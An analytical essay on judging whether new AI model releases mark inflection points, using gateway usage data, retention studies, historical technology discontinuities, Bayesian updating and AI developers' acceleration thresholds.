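The cloud company Vercel publishes a monthly index of traffic through its AI Gateway. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports from the November index that a model typically reaches peak use within about four weeks and has a half-life of about six weeks. In September, almost 17% of usage was on models less than two weeks old. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* also reports from the index that over half of requests to language models went to models less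 than two months old, up from under three in ten, and that three in four teams using a model had switched to another within a month of its peak.

The half-life and the three-in-four figure are hard to reconcile if both are measured from the peak. If teams leave at a steady rate and three-quarters have left after a month, half have left after about two weeks. The figures fit if the half-life is measured from release, with four weeks to reach the peak and two more to lose half the teams. Otherwise the half-life must measure something else, such as the number of requests.

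Part of this speed comes from how often suppliers release models. SoftwareSeni's *The Model Release Treadmill* (2026), an article by a software vendor, reports that the gap between Google's Pro models fell from 34 weeks to 13. Someone who always used the latest Pro model would have spent about 26% of the time on a model less than two months old under the old schedule and 67% under the new one. Tunguz's *The AI Colander* (2026) estimates that the average frontier model holds the lead for 41 days, which is almost exactly Vercel's half-life. Teams that always switched to the leading model could produce a half-life of about that length even if each new leader was only slightly better than the last.

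Vercel's sample leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps, and businesses that buy directly from one developer. Clubic points out that easy switching is the main attraction of Vercel's gateway, so frequent switching among its customers is unsurprising. Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA más adoptado de Vercel* (2026) says the data may understate the use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

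Large customers also dominate any count of requests or tokens. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (May 2026) found that teams making over 10 million requests a month regularly used 35 models on average, while those making 1,000 to 10,000 used three. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter, another gateway, used two or more models in a month.

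Outside the gateways, replacing a model can take much more than changing a setting. Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un* describes an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI projects at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their organisation had replaced the model in a working system during the past year. Among those organisations, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra technical work. In 45% of cases, the results got worse, the company had to rebuild part of the application, or it went back to the old model. Companies like these may keep a model long after a better one appears, so slow displacement doesn't show that progress has stalled.

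Even on Vercel's gateway, about a fifth of teams still used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was more than a year old. Haiku was Anthropic's cheapest model, but other companies sold much cheaper ones. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Haiku cost just over two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token in July. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth of the average and DeepSeek's V4 Flash a sixteenth. So price can explain why a team would choose Haiku over Opus, but not why it would stay with Haiku rather than move to V4 Flash. The most likely reason is that Haiku already did the job reliably, and testing a replacement takes time.

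Usage of some older models grew. In July, GPT-5-Nano, whose model family was almost a year old, accounted for 85% of the growth in OpenAI's token volume on the gateway.

### Cheaper, newer or better?

Between April and July, Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40% to 11%, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. V4 Flash alone processed more tokens than all of Google's models. It was DeepSeek's cheapest model and its gains were mostly in consumer applications, so token share alone is not enough to conclude that DeepSeek had made a breakthrough. Anthropic still received 65% of the spending, with 30% of the tokens. Tunguz (2026) reported in August that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that were not state of the art.

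*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But expensive models are often better, so this comparison can't show what happens when a similar model appears at a lower price.

Claude Fable 5 is a more direct case. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Fable 5's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, while the share of Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token, grew to 22.5%. Nine in ten teams using Fable 5 cut back, and more of them switched to Opus 5 than to other models. Simon Willison counts Fable 5 as one of the year's three inflection points, and he could still be right, because a model can make a new kind of work possible even if users move that work to a cheaper successor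 within weeks.

Customers who pay more for a new model give better evidence that they think it is more capable. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days after Vercel added Astra in September, it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models, and its share stayed between 28% and 39% for about the next two weeks. However, Astra and Sol together accounted for 71% of the spending on OpenAI's models but only 27% of the tokens. If Astra accounted for a third of the spending, at twice Sol's price, it processed only about 8% of the tokens.

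Changing the default model can also shift a lot of work from one model to another. CXM's *Vercel's CEO Just Declared the Single AI Vendor Model Dead* (2026) reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its AI spending nearly in half by changing its default models. Anyone there who used the default switched models without having to evaluate either one.

An older model's share of usage can also fall sharply when few users have left it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July, and by the end of the month it processed 82% of the tokens that Vercel's customers sent to Kimi models. Meanwhile, the total volume for Kimi models more than quadrupled, and the older models' volume fell only slightly. If the total had grown to five times its former size, the older models' remaining 18% would have been 90% of their former volume. Vercel concluded that the demand for K3 was new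 rather than taken from the older models.

Fast adoption doesn't require a generally capable model either. The fastest-adopted model in the gateway's history is Jev, from TypeSafe AI, which chooses from a set of permitted answers and can't write free text. Almost 13% of paying teams used it within 24 hours, and Cadena 3 reports that 35% had within two weeks. Vercel replaced GPT-6 Luna with Jev for identifying harmful commands. Jev became useful enough for sorting and classifying by doing one thing cheaply and quickly, so its adoption isn't evidence about the capabilities of frontier models.

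### Do a model's first users stay?

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a way to detect inflection points from usage. They grouped each model's users by the month they first tried it, then counted how many used it in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using that model in the fifth month.

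The researchers call this the Cinderella "Glass Slipper" effect. In their account, developers have valuable tasks that no existing model can do, and they try each new model on them. The first model that works becomes part of their software and habits, so they keep it even when other models catch up. Continued use by early users would then indicate a capability inflection point, and its absence would suggest that the model could do little that others couldn't.

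The explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The researchers had no access to prompts or answers, so they didn't know whether earlier models had failed at a loyal user's task, and instead inferred the breakthrough from the loyalty it was supposed to explain.

A difference in who joins early could produce the same pattern. Suppose 70% of established professional users stay for five months, compared with 10% of people who are just curious. If half the launch group are professionals, 40% of the group will stay. If one in ten of a later group are professionals, 16% will stay. The gap would appear even if the model could do nothing new, as long as professionals switched to it first.

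The study also counts a user as retained if they return at all in a given month, so someone who moved 95% of their work to a newer model would still count. This may be why the result fits poorly with Vercel's token data. In October 2025, customers split their Claude Sonnet tokens among versions 3.7, 4 and 4.5, but by January most went to 4.5. The two gateways have different customers, but their results are compatible if many people kept Sonnet 4 for a few jobs and did most of their work with other models.

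Several of the study's examples show why retention is a poor test of a breakthrough. People who started using GPT-4o Mini at its launch in July 2024 were unusually likely to stay with it, yet it was a small, cheap model and less capable than GPT-4o, which was already on sale. It may have been the first model to do certain jobs at an affordable price. Few users stayed with Gemini 2.0 Flash, whenever they started, but it was still among the most heavily used models on OpenRouter. Users of two DeepSeek models left and then came back. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek a better fit, but a price change or a fault at a rival could also have brought them back.

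Vercel's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 provide another check, because the release was ordinary by Anthropic's own measure, close to the old trend line. It came out on 16 April and took nearly a quarter of the Opus family's tokens that month. If traffic was even across April, it had about half of the family's tokens on the days it was available. Vercel found that it was taking share from Opus 4.6 along nearly the same curve as earlier upgrades. Sonnet 4.6 had also taken most of its family's traffic by its first full month. The older versions remained available, so forced retirement can't explain why users switched in either case.

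By contrast, in its first four days Fable 5 received only 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Ranking releases by how quickly they displaced older models would put Opus 4.7 well above Fable 5, probably because Opus 4.7 was an easy upgrade within the same family, while Fable 5 was an expensive addition.

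So neither retention nor the speed of displacement separates releases that crossed a threshold from ordinary ones. High retention is consistent with a usefulness threshold, including one that depends on price, but it can't show whether capability jumped or improved steadily. OpenRouter's study also ends in November 2025, too early to show whether the first users of Claude Opus 4.5 stayed. In July 2026, Tunguz still put models' retention between high single digits and about 40%, with the most loyal early groups near the top of that range at month five. He placed that between the retention of a mobile game and that of a social network.

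### Users who wanted the old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users objected that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. A usage chart for the launch would have shown GPT-4o losing nearly all its ChatGPT users overnight, even though some of them preferred it. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, according to SoftwareSeni. Developers also had problems at the GPT-5 launch, and Docker's *The GPT-5 Launch Broke the AI Internet* uses it as a lesson in building software that keeps working when a model suddenly becomes unavailable.

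Something similar happened in November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026) reports that users called the change painful and said the replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior. Testers at Every similarly complained that GPT-6.2 Astra wrote worse than its predecessor. Neither protest shows how many people felt this way, since contented users had no reason to post.

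A model can be better overall without being able to replace the old one. Suppose two models receive these invented scores.

| | Old model only | New model only | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Writing | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 70 | 80 | 85 |

The new model has the higher average, and a user who divides their time equally between the two kinds of work gains 10 points by switching. But that user would gain 15 points by keeping both models and using each for what it does better, and someone who only writes loses 10 points when the supplier withdraws the old model. An index such as the ECI could correctly rank the new model higher even though it is worse for that writer.

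Some of the protests may come from personal attachment, because people get used to a chatbot's tone. That is a weaker reason to discount protests about writing than about mathematics, since tone is part of what users want from a piece of writing. Forced retirement is a more serious problem for forecasters because it hides these preferences. Use of the old model falls to zero whether or not the new one is better. Anthropic planned to withdraw Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026, with about 62 days' notice. Sonnet 4 had kept many of its first users on OpenRouter, and those who remained would have had to stop using it then, even if they still preferred it.

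### Did people produce more?

Usage can also rise without people achieving more. In TechRadar's *What AI usage is really telling us about enterprise adoption*, Vercel's chief technology officer warns about "tokenmaxxing", in which staff maximise their AI use to meet targets or climb internal leaderboards. Amazon reportedly shut down such a leaderboard. Counts of finished work are harder to inflate by running more agents, if someone checks the work.

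Software security is the most striking example. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known security flaws) in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, so the earlier record was at most about 430. When Anthropic announced the model in April, partners in its Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix flaws.

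AI probably found many of these flaws, given the timing and size of the increase. It is less clear how much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview being better than earlier models. Project Glasswing gave large organisations a reason to search their software at the same time, and some of them might have found hundreds of flaws with Claude Opus 4.6 if they had searched as hard. Other developers' models were improving too. Organisations also often wait to disclose a flaw until they have a fix, so the June total could include several months of discoveries.

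The increase may also be temporary, because old software contains flaws that accumulated over years. Suppose the organisations normally disclose 400 flaws a month and a new model makes another 4,400 old ones easy to find. If they clear this backlog evenly over four months, they will disclose 1,500 a month and then return to 400. In that case, it would be wrong to extend the June figure as a trend or to treat the later fall as a sign that AI had stopped improving. Running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same unpatched code would help isolate the newer model's contribution.

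A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity in ordinary programming by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Programmers whose activity nearly tripled could honestly say that their work had changed dramatically, even though people waiting for new software would have noticed much less.

The two figures are compatible if writing code is a modest part of producing a release. A 30% rise in releases means each one takes about 77% as long as before. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, coding must have taken about 36% of the original time. Review, testing and deciding what to build would account for the rest. Less favourable explanations are also possible, such as agents producing more code for the same result or people starting projects they never finish. The 180% is an upper figure, so the calculation may also exaggerate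 the gap.

These two results could help a forecaster avoid the common mistake of assuming that twice as many tokens or code changes means twice as much useful output, though neither measures how much one model improved on the last. A better model might also raise output only after organisations change how they review and release software, so flat output in the first few months would be weak evidence against a breakthrough.

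### Which usage pattern would be strong evidence?

The best evidence would come from following the same teams before and after a release, while the old model stayed available at its old price. Each team would have a record of jobs that had failed on every model it tried, and that its staff did by hand or left undone. If the team gave those jobs to the new model, paid more for it, and still used it for them months later, then discounts, default settings and forced retirement could not explain the change. The team's output of checked, finished work should also rise. The pattern would have to appear in many unrelated organisations, and on a larger scale than after an ordinary release such as Opus 4.7.

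That would be strong evidence that the release had crossed a usefulness threshold for many people at once, but it would not by itself show a slope change.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export-control order forced the company to suspend it until 1 July. The suspension nearly provided part of this test. If teams had completed their Fable 5 jobs on Opus 4.8, the new model would have been a convenience, but if the jobs had stopped and then resumed in July, it would have been making work possible that the older model could not do.

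Vercel reported that Fable 5's daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but that nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. That share doesn't show whether the June teams had lost interest. If 500 teams used it in June, nine in ten of the July teams would be new whether all 500 returned alongside 4,500 new teams or only 50 returned alongside 450 new ones. Vercel could distinguish these cases by publishing the share of June's teams that returned, along with what happened to their workloads during the suspension.

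## How forecasters should treat claims of a new era

When people announce a new era, forecasters usually have to respond before the best evidence exists. In the first week they have users' reports, the developer's scores and perhaps one outside index. Retention figures and controlled comparisons take months, and the next few releases, which show whether the pace has changed, can take longer. Until then, a forecast depends heavily on how often releases break a trend.

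### How often progress jumps

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for abrupt jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years of progress.

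AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does not count progress as a jump if it only makes up for a long pause. By that rule, the ECI's rapid gains in late 2025 would not count either, because they only made up for two slow months.

Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Ten of them produced a robust jump of more than a century, meaning that a researcher judged the new record to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

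Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten large events. Progress afterwards varied a great deal, as four of them show.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the old rate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Four taller pyramids within about a century, then no new record for nearly 4,000 years |
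| The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 | No larger ship for about 40 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | The cable failed after about a month, and its replacement took eight years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 | Records rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 |

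Forecasters can't tell from the size of a jump whether it is a one-off or the start of a new rate of progress. Someone who extrapolated from the Great Eastern would have expected giant ships that nobody built for decades. But treating the superconductor as a one-off would have meant missing a much faster pace. Grace thinks that in cases like the superconductor and the pyramids, the jump was mainly the start of a new rate of progress.

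A record-breaking technology can also be of little use. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words.

Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots did this in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace argues that people could plausibly have predicted a similar jump, from bombers to intercontinental missiles, by watching how quickly rockets were improving.

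These cases don't show how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose them for seeming abrupt. It gathered about ninety suggestions, some through a bounty, and pursued those it could find data for. About 32% of the trends it studied contained a large, robust jump, and AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often such jumps occur in similar trends. The count also depends on which curve a researcher expects the trend to follow. If ship sizes were already following a hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend rather than 400.

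The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a Wikipedia list of 50 technologies, which its editors had probably not chosen for abruptness. He judged that 19 had progressed abruptly at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the abrupt cases big (24% of the list). He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and so estimated that roughly 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump. He relied on quick reading and his own judgement, and suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps. A list of famous inventions may also favour abrupt ones.

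Both studies measure whether a technology ever jumped, often over a century or more, while a forecaster wants to know about one release. AI Impacts' finding that only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps is closer to what the forecaster needs. None of those jumps were in AI. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition didn't jump that far either with AlexNet, the 2012 model that many people credit with starting the deep-learning boom, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

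However, a ten-year jump is far too high a bar for recent AI. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's old trend. At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump on the ECI would be 150 points, about four times the whole rise from GPT-4 to mid-2026. The index's own history is a better guide to smaller breaks, although it offers a very small sample. By December 2025, 17 models had set records on it, and analysts had found one convincing break among them, in 2024, a rate of about 6%.

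### From a claim to a probability

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of notable releases are real breaks, meaning a level jump or a slope change, and that people announce a new era after 90% of real breaks and 30% of ordinary releases. Out of 1,000 releases, 50 are real breaks, and 45 of those lead to an announcement. Another 285 of the 950 ordinary releases also lead to one. So when people announce a new era, the chance of a real break is 45 in 330, or about 14%.

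The announcement nearly triples the probability, but a break is still unlikely because ordinary releases are so much more common. Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to extend:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence appears after a break as after an ordinary release. Here it is 90/30, or 3, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 3 to 19.

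Suppose an independent index is well above trend after 70% of breaks and 5% of ordinary releases, a ratio of 14. A high reading then raises the odds of a break from 3:19 to 42:19, or a probability of about 69%. If the index is not well above trend, the probability falls back to about 5%, its level before the announcement. Forecasters using the ECI were in roughly this second position after November 2025, at least on whether the trend had broken.

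The 69% assumes that the index and the announcement are wrong for unrelated reasons, but they may share a cause. A developer that trains a model heavily on programming can impress programmers and also raise the model's score on an index full of programming tests. Suppose that shared causes make the index read high after 15%, instead of 5%, of the ordinary releases that people hail as a new era. The ratio then falls from 14 to less than 5, and the probability falls from 69% to 42%. If people made the announcement only because they had seen the index, the index adds no further evidence and the probability stays at 14%.

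Repetition causes the same mistake more easily. A forecaster who treats three articles as three independent announcements would multiply the odds by 3 three times, raising the probability from 5% to 59%. If all three articles relied on the same programmer, the forecaster should multiply the odds only once, which gives 14%.

A ratio of 14 is also generous for the methods analysts use now. Ho and colleagues' simulations had a 38% false-alarm rate, which would make the ratio only 2.6 even if the method never missed a real acceleration. In the example, a positive result would then raise the probability from 14% to 29%.

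The prior matters just as much. With both pieces of evidence at full strength, a prior of 1.4% rises to a 37% probability of a break, and a prior of 10% rises to 82%. Two careful people could therefore read the same announcement and the same index and disagree about whether a break was likely. They would make more progress by debating how often breaks happen than by trading more anecdotes about the new model.

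### What each kind of break does to a date

A forecaster who accepts that the trend has changed still has to decide what to do with the old projection. Suppose an ability is expected once the frontier gains another 30 points, and the old pace is 15 points a year. The table shows the wait in months for this target and for one twice as far away.

| What the release did | 30 points away | 60 points away |
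|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 24 | 48 |
| Level jump of 6 points | 19 | 43 |
| Doubled the pace for six months | 18 | 42 |
| Doubled the pace for good | 12 | 24 |

The level jump brings both dates forward by about five months. A lasting change of pace halves each wait, so it brings distant targets forward by much more. A temporary change of pace has nearly the same effect on these dates as a jump. If the release only crossed a usefulness threshold, the date for reaching the target score doesn't change. Forecasts of how much people will use or spend on AI may still have to change at once.

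A one-time 6-point jump and a doubled pace of progress are hard to tell apart early on. Six months after the release, the frontier would be 13.5 points above its starting level with the jump and 15 points above with the doubled pace. After nine months the difference would be about 5 points, which a few good measurements might detect. But if the pace has doubled, by then the frontier would be three-quarters of the way to the 30-point target.

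Waiting for certainty would use up most of the warning time. A forecaster can instead assign probabilities to several possible dates. Suppose the chance of a break from the old trend is 69%, split evenly between a jump in level and a lasting change of pace. The chance of reaching the target within a year is then about one in three, compared with almost zero under the old trend. Someone who had to prepare for the target would miss that early possibility if they saw only the average wait of 18 months.

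### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay from April 2026, makes one of the boldest extrapolations from Mythos Preview. It multiplies the two months since Opus 4.6 by 4.28, the higher of Anthropic's two slope ratios, to get about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. If the time horizon doubles every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, which would raise the 50% horizon from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours.

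METR measured at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so the extrapolation was probably too high. The essay also contained the data for a better estimate. It put the gap between the two models' scores, read off Anthropic's chart, at about 8 points, which would have taken roughly six months at the old pace. Six months is two doublings, which gives 48 hours. That is within METR's interval, although METR's tasks cannot confirm a figure that high.

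As evidence for a long horizon, the author cited another result from Anthropic, in which Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. With only three tasks, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 99% could plausibly have produced that result.

The essay then considers what would happen if the horizon doubled every month. By the end of 2026 it would be 11,136 hours, or more than five working years. The essay doesn't present this as likely and says Mythos Preview is probably an outlier. The figure is also extremely sensitive to the number of doublings. The essay allows for seven more, but nearly nine months of the year remained, and two extra doublings would make it 21 working years.

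The author also put the one-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI timelines. After an adjustment for the starting date, the model predicted that an AI capable of automating all AI research would arrive in about February 2027. With a two-month doubling time, it predicted August 2027. It is too early to score either prediction.

The same author had recently made the opposite mistake, and admits that a previous article on the pace of progress "completely failed to anticipate" the jump. Other forecasts had also been too low. METR's original paper gave a doubling time of seven months, but mentioned that it might have been shorter since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* gives this shorter doubling time as three to five months, based on only six data points.

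Anyone who ignored those six points would soon have made forecasts that were too low. METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, and Opus 4.5 came out nine months later. Over that period, a seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of 144 minutes, and a four-month doubling time 281. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 on its older tasks was 289 minutes, much closer to the faster pace, though too uncertain to rule out 144.

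Well-informed people also underestimated Anthropic in 2026. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up for the year. METR's estimate was 1.9 times. thezvi thinks anyone who had to change their mind a lot in November had already made a mistake, because six weeks earlier Anthropic's own estimate had reached at least 1.5 times.

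Expecting less was reasonable because other work can become the bottleneck. A reader commenting on an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa about Anthropic's researcher uplift pointed out that if coding takes half of working time and nothing can substitute for the other half, even infinitely fast coding could at most double output. Greenblatt's range may also be closer to the truth than it looks, since METR did not rule out a true speed-up of about 1.3.

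These few forecasts happened to attract attention, so they can't show how often forecasters are wrong in each direction. But the errors have recognisable causes. The 87-hour estimate treated two months of unusually fast progress as an established rate. The low forecasts relied on the long-run rate, or on general arguments about diminishing returns, after newer data had begun to suggest faster progress.

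### How far to move

A forecaster can reduce both errors by averaging the old pace and the newly measured one, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain:

estimate = (w₀ × old pace + w₁ × new pace) / (w₀ + w₁)

Each weight is 1 divided by the square of the uncertainty. Suppose the forecaster expects the future pace to be within about 5 points a year of the old one, and a new model's score typically differs from its underlying trend by 3 points. That 3-point error changes the measured pace by 3 points a year when the pace is measured over a full year, but by 18 points a year when it is measured over two months.

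| Evidence | Old pace | Measured pace | Uncertainty | Estimate | Ratio to old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, bend at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 18 | 19.4 | 1.2 |
| Mythos Preview, bend at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 8 | 19.2 | 1.2 |
| A pace 1.9 times as fast for a year | 13.6 | 25.8 | 3 | 22.6 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's ratios of 1.86 and 4.3 lead to almost the same estimate here, because the steeper slope comes from a shorter period and so gets much less weight. A forecaster who used this method in April would have expected a speed-up of about 1.2 times. If METR's later estimate is right, that forecast moved in the right direction but was too low, and another year of data would have corrected most of the error.

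The result depends on how much change the forecaster thought possible beforehand. If the initial uncertainty is 10 points a year instead of 5, the two April estimates rise to 28 and 24. The forecaster should base this uncertainty on the history of earlier breaks and set it before seeing the new model's score.

### Rules fixed in advance

Forecasters who choose a test after a release can pick whichever breakpoint or index supports what they already believe. AI developers have tried to avoid this by stating beforehand in their safety policies how much acceleration would count, though their rules differ widely. Anthropic requires a doubling of the pace. OpenAI requires a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives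 no number.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a common minimum in July. A model would cross the threshold if it made progress at least five times as fast as the old trend over at least three months. They calculate the pace from two record-setting models by the same company:

pace = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

C is a model's score on the ECI and t is its release date. If the company's previous record is less than three months old, the calculation uses an earlier record.

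Three months at five times the usual pace produces 15 months of progress, a year more than expected. A year at twice the usual pace also produces an extra year of progress. The rule therefore requires the same amount of extra progress as Anthropic's threshold, but within three months instead of a year.

The old trend is measured over a fixed period, such as 2024. If the period moved forward each year, a gradual acceleration could keep raising the standard without ever exceeding it. A company that sped up by 30% every year would be almost four times as fast after five years, but never more than 1.3 times as fast as the year before.

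Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Mythos Preview using Anthropic's scores. Opus 4.6 was two months old, too recent for the comparison, so they compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145. Mythos Preview scored 161, a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so the ratio was 2.66, below the threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it. Even measured from Opus 4.6, the ratio would have been 3.29, still below the threshold.

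These ratios are rough. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart in Anthropic's system card and put Opus 4.6 at 152, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts it at about 153. That one-point difference lowers the ratio from 3.29 to 2.93. Comparing two models is also more sensitive to luck than fitting a line through many, because an unusually weak earlier model makes the later one look like an acceleration.

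The proposed rule would rarely raise a false alarm, but it could miss a great deal. A company could make progress twice as fast for a year, or for five years, without reaching a ratio of 5. The pace that METR estimated at Anthropic would not trigger the rule, although Anthropic decided in November that it had met its own threshold. Anterola and colleagues intend the rule as a floor that every company should accept, and it suits that purpose better than early warning.

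The rule also cannot distinguish a level jump from a slope change, because it uses only two scores. If two models came out three months apart, a one-off gain worth a year of ordinary progress would cross the threshold, even if the pace returned to normal afterwards. If they came out six months apart, the gain would have to be worth two years. A company could therefore avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release, a problem that Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They would prefer to use the date when each model became available internally, but companies do not always publish it.

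AI Impacts used a simple rule that handles jumps better. Its researchers did not accept a faster trend after one jump, but generally did after two in a row. They measured each jump from the previous record, not from the old trend line. After a 6-point jump, the next model may still be 6 points above the old line, but it does not count as another jump if it has gained only the usual amount since the last record.

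Requiring two jumps in a row also cuts false alarms. If 5% of ordinary releases look like jumps by chance, and the errors are independent, two in a row will both look like jumps only once in 400 times. At the 38% rate from the simulations, this would still happen 14% of the time. Requiring a second jump means waiting for the next record, though a very large acceleration might justify acting sooner.

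Any sharp cut-off causes disputes when the estimate is close to it. Anthropic's August report caused one, as Brinsa recounts, although nothing important changes between METR's figure of 1.97 and the threshold of 2. A probability is more informative than a verdict on whether the threshold was crossed. If METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects roughly bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. That is useful to anyone planning for the possibility, whichever side of the threshold the company decided it was on.

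Whether the cause of faster progress matters depends on the decision. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress might call for more safety measures whatever its cause, because many other risks would also grow faster. A forecaster can also ignore the cause when judging current capabilities, but not when predicting next year's. A company that sped up by making one model larger must keep enlarging its models to keep gaining in the same way, whereas if AI has sped up the research itself, each better model may help produce the next. The rule relies on past results, so it would tend to detect that feedback late, because the gains in a new model come from work done before that model could help.

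### A procedure for the next claim

Simon Willison's undecided verdict on Claude Fable 5.2 is a convenient example because nobody yet knows the answer. A forecaster could make it testable as follows, again using illustrative figures.

1. Name the claim. "Fable 5.2 is an inflection point" can mean that it completes week-long programming jobs four times out of five from a written description, which is a usefulness threshold. It can mean that the frontier is now 6 points above its old trend, which is a level jump. Or it can mean that the frontier will gain 30 points over the next year instead of 15, which is a slope change. Each needs its own probability.

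2. Choose the comparison model. For usefulness, it should be whatever people would otherwise use, such as Opus 5.5, in the same harness and with the same budget. For the trend, it should be the best earlier model from any developer. Comparing Fable 5.2 only with older Claude models tests Anthropic's pace, not the industry's.

3. Fix the test before looking at the results. Write down the tasks, the old pace and the period it comes from, and use the same kind of date for every model. Then run the test on earlier releases to see how often it raises a false alarm. If it does so for a third of ordinary releases, a positive result deserves only a small update.

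4. Wait for the next releases, but revise the forecast in the meantime. Keep separate dates for an ordinary release, a level jump and a faster pace, each with its own probability. Set a review for when two more models have broken the record or nine months have passed, whichever comes first. If nobody has released a better model by then, that is evidence too.

5. State what would reverse the update. If the next two record-setting models gain only 15 points a year after Fable 5.2, drop the slope change and keep the level jump. If the record stands still until the old trend catches up, drop the jump as well. If Opus 5.5 completes the same week-long jobs nearly as often in the same harness, drop the claim that Fable 5.2 made them possible, however impressive its results looked on the day it came out.
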